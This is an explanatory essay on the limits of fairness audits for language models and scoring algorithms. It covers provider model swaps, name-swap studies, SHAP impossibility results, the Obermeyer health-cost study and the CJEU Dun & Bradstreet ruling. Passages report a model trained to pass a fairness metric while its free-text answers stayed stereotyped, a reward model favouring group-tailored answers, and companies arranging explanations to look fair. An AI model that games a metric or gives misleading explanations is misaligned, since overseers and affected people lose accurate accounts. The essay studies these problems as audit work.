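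Of the four models in the first audit, only a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the model invested in one kind of founder than another.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
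| French over White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Woman over man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

A joint test of nine such effects found a significant change over the year (p = 0.005). But no single effect changed significantly after correction when Facchini treated the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the sample. The evidence therefore shows that the overall pattern changed, but not which effects changed. The 2025 records also do not show which model answered, so OpenAI could have replaced the model or changed how it ran it.

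Facchini repeated the test only once for each 2026 model, so the study provides little evidence of how much results vary from run to run. GPT-4.1's results barely changed between September and October 2026, but Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in those five weeks, although the model's name stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run, though the change was not significant after correction. Several runs at each date would show whether results vary more over a year than over a day.

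All the successors of the 2025 models also favoured elite graduates, but the bias could take a different form. DeepSeek's older model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, among the founders it funded, gave them €30,435 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more, so an audit of the amounts alone would have shown a large improvement.

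From Mistral's older model to its newer one, the gap fell from €24,084 to €19,691, but the effect in standard deviations rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the newer model's amounts varied much less. As with DeepSeek, Facchini tested the older model in 2025 and its successor in 2026, so the year between tests may account for some of the difference.

The providers' stated notice periods for changes ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for one of the audited models, although their policies were to give six. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026. According to Facchini, it disclosed this in a changelog but not in the model's responses. An employer relying on New York City's annual audit could therefore be using a model that nobody has tested. Facchini recommends recording which model answers each request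 and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can decide when to change it.

### Which comparison would settle the disagreement?

| Study | Cue | Output | Who had the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukk | Name | Rating of aid requests | Minority claimants, slightly |
| Lukk | Name | Ranking of aid requests | White over Asian claimants, slightly |
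| *The Audit Decides the Verdict* | Name | Ratings, decisions and rankings, no employer described | Nobody, after correction |
| Karvonen and Marks | Name or college | Interview decision, real employer described | Black and female candidates |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns and descriptions | Salary estimate | Men, with racial differences that varied by model |

All these results could be correct. The difference in output most likely explains the disagreement about gender. The description of the employer may well explain the disagreement about race in hiring, but the two studies also used different models and CVs. Karvonen and Marks told the models not to discriminate, which might have led them to overcorrect, while the prompts in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* did not. The age of the models could also matter. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* cites work by Gao and colleagues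 in which the direction of racial bias in CV screening reversed between older and newer models. The cue could explain other differences, since the triage teams that rated Black patients as more urgent received the patient's race as an explicit label.

The deciding experiment would keep the CVs and names the same and change one of these factors at a time. A tester could run the CVs from Karvonen and Marks on their open-weight models, which are still available unchanged, and on the five newer ones. Each model would judge every CV with and without the employer's description, and with and without the instruction not to discriminate. The age of the models would explain the conflict if the description created a gap only in the older ones, and the setting would explain it if the description created a gap in both. Asking each model for both an interview decision and a salary would test the explanation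 for gender.

The experiment would also need two placebos: a second name from the same group and a neutral paragraph as long as the employer's description. If changing the name flips about 10% of decisions, detecting a five-point change in the gap from one setting to the other takes about 630 CVs, each submitted under both names in both settings. That is more than fifty times the twelve hiring profiles in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*.

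## What can consistency not show?

A lender's model could pass every test described so far, giving Emily and Latoya the same decision, steps and letter on every run and in every setting, and still be wrong about both of them. The scoring rule used earlier subtracts 3 points for each thousand of debt, so someone who earns 32,000 and owes 10,000 scores 50, below the required 60. If repayment records justified subtracting only 1 point per thousand, the score should have been 70 and the lender should have approved the loan.

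Swapping names can't reveal this error, because the error affects everyone with the same debt equally. A directional test can't reveal it either, since more debt does lower the score. The lender has to compare its scores with what borrowers later repaid. It still won't know whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it approves a small random sample of them.

A letter that tells every refused applicant only that the application "does not meet requirements" is perfectly consistent but uninformative. A tester can reveal this by checking whether two applicants refused for different reasons, such as low income and heavy debt, receive different letters, as they should.

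### When the right answer depends on the group

Doctors commonly diagnose anaemia when haemoglobin is below 13 grams per decilitre of blood in men and below 12 in women who are not pregnant. A haemoglobin of 12.5 therefore counts as anaemia in a man but not in a woman. A model that gives both the same diagnosis passes an invariance test but is wrong about one of them.

For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of requests that differ only in a stated race or gender. A language model, following a policy developed with experts, labelled 1,737 pairs "invariant", meaning that both versions should get the same answer. It labelled another 379 "dependent" because the attribute changes what a correct answer contains, for example by altering a health risk. For the remaining 466, either approach was reasonable. An audit that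 expected the same answer in every pair would therefore penalise correct answers in about 15% of them. The researchers acknowledge that the labels rest on contestable judgments.

### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year, and health systems treated that prediction as a measure of need. The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

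| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the threshold for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. The researchers suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' behaviour led them to receive less care. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated their need.

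None of the consistency tests would have found this fault. Changing a patient's race could not change the score, because race was not an input. An explanation that listed last year's hospital visits and prescriptions could have been accurate, stable and equally detailed for everyone. The researchers found the fault only when they compared the scores with a separate measure of health. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and argue that audits should ask who chose the target and why.

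That separate measure, a count of diagnosed conditions, could understate the gap because people who see doctors less often may get fewer diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia, and found that at the same score, Black patients were less healthy on all of them.

The researchers then trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The better-known figure, an increase from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. Ragnedda and Ruiu present the 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need,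 but the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which is not available when the prediction is made.

### Two models that agree on every known case

Suppose a lender's records come from a town where every White applicant lives in the North postcode and every Black applicant in the South. One model subtracts 10 points from Black applicants, and another subtracts 10 points from anyone in the South.

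| Applicant | In the records? | Model using race | Model using postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, North | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Black, South | Yes | −10 | −10 |
| Black, North | No | −10 | 0 |
| White, South | No | 0 | −10 |

The models agree on every recorded case. So does any model that subtracts *a* points for being Black and *b* points for living in the South, as long as

$$a+b=10$$

A million more records from the same town would only repeat this equation.

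Some explanations also fail to distinguish the two models. If half the town is Black, the average penalty is 5 points, and a Black applicant in the South scores 5 points below average. The version of SHAP that fills in only realistic combinations assigns −2.5 points each to race and postcode for both models. The version that also tries unrealistic combinations assigns the full −5 to race for one model and to postcode for the other.

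A tester who can query the model needs only one more case, an invented Black applicant in the North, whose penalty is *a*. Without such access, the tester needs records that break the pattern, perhaps from a more integrated town. A change in postcode boundaries would also help, because it would give some residents a new postcode without changing anything else about them.

If the lender uses postcode, swapping an applicant's race will not change the score, yet every Black applicant in the town will still lose 10 points. Whether that penalty is justified depends partly on why people in the South repay less often, if they do. They might have less stable jobs, or earlier lenders might have charged them more. Answering these questions requires evidence about the town, which queries to the model cannot provide.

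Kusner and Loftus similarly argue, in a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that many different causal accounts can fit the same data, so choosing between them takes experiments, expert knowledge and stated assumptions. They also warn that name swaps can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of something as complex as ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

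### Can outside testing ever certify fair reasoning?

Popoola and Sheppard argue that a model's outputs alone cannot reveal unfairness. Part of their argument is that unfairness is a causal question about what would have happened to the same person with a different protected attribute, but each person's record shows only one value of that attribute. Detecting unfairness therefore requires altered cases, assumptions about which people are comparable, or knowledge of the causes behind the data. They add that even infinite data would not help, because model outputs do not contain the missing information.

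The town's records support the first part of this argument. The last claim is too strong if the tester can submit altered applications, because the model's output for a Black applicant in the North would provide the missing information. That output would show which input the lender's model uses, but not whether using postcode is fair.

Popoola and Sheppard also sketch a proof that assumes a model behaves fairly on every case the tester submits and unfairly on real applicants. An explanation method that uses only the submitted cases cannot distinguish this model from a fair one. This is a real possibility, because a company can arrange explanations to look fair when the model behind them is not. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanation methods applied from outside are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness".

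The formal statement covers explanations for all inputs, but the sketch establishes a match only for the tested ones. If the two models' explanations matched for every person, both models would meet Popoola and Sheppard's condition for fair explanations or both would fail it, because that condition depends only on the explanations. The sketch supports a narrower claim, that passing a set of tests guarantees nothing about untested cases unless something connects them to the tested ones. The same is true of any software that people test only from outside.

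Random sampling can provide that connection. Suppose an inspector draws 300 applications at random from those the lender received, changes the name on each and finds that no decision changes. If changing the name altered 1% or more of decisions, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspector can be fairly confident that the name change alters fewer than 1% of decisions, provided the model gives stable answers, handles the copies like real applications and stays the same after the test. To check the last two conditions, the inspector needs access to the lender's logs but doesn't need to understand how the model works internally.

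Consistency testing gives a statistical bound on one kind of failure, but it does not certify that a model reasons fairly. Each violation confirmed by an outside audit raises the minimum amount of unfairness, while finding none does not establish a minimum amount of fairness. Popoola and Sheppard's claim that outside audits give a "lower bound on procedural fairness" therefore seems backwards.

### Equal SHAP values, opposite behaviour

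Feature attributions have another limit, even when nobody is trying to deceive the tester. Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone, and SHAP compares each applicant with a typical applicant who earns 40,000.

| Income | Score from lender A | Score from lender B |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 46 | 54 |
| 32,000 (the applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| 34,000 | 54 | 46 |
| 40,000 (typical) | 60 | 60 |

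Income's SHAP value is 50 − 60 = −10 at both lenders. Earning another 2,000 would raise the applicant's score by 4 points at lender A and lower it by 4 at lender B. The SHAP value is correct in both cases, but it does not show whether more income would raise or lower the score.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result for methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the comparison group. It is linear if, when a model only adds separate effects, each feature gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties, though Integrated Gradients needs access to the model's internals.

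The theorem starts with any two ways a model might behave near a particular applicant, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. If the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, it contains a model of each kind that gives income the same share. Someone who sees only the shares therefore can't be sure of doing better than guessing. If specificity is the chance of correctly recognising a rising score and sensitivity the chance of correctly recognising a falling one, each for the least favourable model, then

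$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour most attribution methods describe correctly. It also does not apply to the gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change in a feature, when the question is about sufficiently small changes.

Real models might be easier to interpret than the worst case, so the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the image datasets.

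In an audit, comparing the average shares for men and women therefore does not show whether the model would respond to both groups in the same way if their income or debt changed.

Direct testing can answer such questions. To find out whether another 2,000 of income would help, the tester submits the application with an income of 34,000. Checking a whole range of values takes more queries, and Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many. Suppose a feature can rise by up to δ, an effect of at least ε matters, and the output never changes more than *L* times as fast as the feature. With *n* randomly chosen values, a simple test never gives a false alarm and detects a real effect with a probability of at least

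$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For a 5% change in the feature, a 1% change in the output and *L* = 1, five queries give a detection rate of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten features, the researchers estimate that a detection rate above 90% would take about 20,000 queries.

The guarantee depends on *L*, the limit on how abruptly the model's output can change. A yes-or-no decision with a sharp cut-off has no such limit, so the tester should use the underlying score if the lender will provide it. Without a limit, the model could behave differently in a narrow range that none of the queries reached. Popoola and Sheppard use the same gap in their proof.

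### Training a model to pass

A developer can also train a model to treat matched requests alike. Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned a small language model only on conversations that did not mention people. They then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a second model, the reward model, scores the answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The answers became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew.

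The reward model contributed to this. It scored the same answer higher when the request mentioned a White person instead of a Black one in 69.0% of comparisons, and when it mentioned a man instead of a woman in 73.8%. A constant preference of this kind would do no harm, because training compares only answers to the same request. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers written for the group named in the request, which rewarded the language model for tailoring its answers.

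The researchers tried four ways to counteract this, and each slowed the growth of the bias but did not prevent it. One of them, Response Matching, penalised the model when its next-word probabilities differed between the two versions of a request. It did well on tests with fixed answer options but much worse on free text. When asked about the role of a male change management executive, the model listed duties such as managing risk and measuring performance. It described a female executive as an "Inclusion Champion" who brings a gender perspective to every initiative.

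The model's behaviour on those two requests was nearly identical by the measure used in training, with an average divergence below 0.01. That measure is a form of fixed replay that compares only the next word, so it misses differences that build up over a whole answer.

Developers can't test a model with the same measure they trained it on. A good score shows that the training reduced the measured difference, but the model may not have become fairer in other respects. The test should use new cases, other cues for the same groups, and a different scoring method.

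Demir and colleagues did much of this. They held back a quarter of the data in each training run, used outside benchmarks and had three other language models judge the free-text answers. The best of their four methods swaps the gender or race words in an answer and compares the reward scores of the two versions under the same request. The judges rated this method highest, but the researchers had chosen one of its settings partly because it gave the best judge score. Each judge also saw only one version and had to predict how it would assess the other, so it could easily miss a small but regular difference.

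Different tests could lead to different conclusions. On BBQ, a social-bias benchmark, the model with ordinary training looked no more biased than the others, but its free-text answers got the worst ratings on all four of the judges' criteria. In another experiment, the training data included pairs whose answers should differ. The best method again improved the judges' ratings on pairs that called for the same answer. But on a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions, the gap between groups was as large as with ordinary training. The model also answered fewer questions correctly when the right answer required treating groups differently.

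### What the EU court asked for

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached her score, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. That explanation might have been true, but the company could have given it to every customer. According to AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, the information she received suggested a fairly good rating, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court found the explanation insufficient.

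The case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as C-203/22, and in February 2025 the court ruled on what EU data protection law requires in such situations. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to state how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

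A consistency test can supply part of this. Rerunning the assessment with a different address or age for the customer would show whether either change alters the result. But the procedure itself is harder to recover from outside, as the race and postcode models show, and a surrogate only imitates it. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) warns that the kind of individual explanation the court had in mind may be costly to produce and still only approximate.

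The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) also records the minimum disclosure that an expert appointed by the Vienna court considered necessary. The customer should receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's explanation. Consistency across customers would then help to verify a stated procedure, which is a more modest task than discovering an unknown one.

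An accurate explanation given to one person can still leave a fault hidden. A hospital could have truthfully told a patient that the health algorithm predicted her future costs from last year's insurance claims. She might have asked why it predicted cost, but without the medical records that Obermeyer and colleagues used, she could not have known that Black patients with her score were sicker than White patients with the same score.
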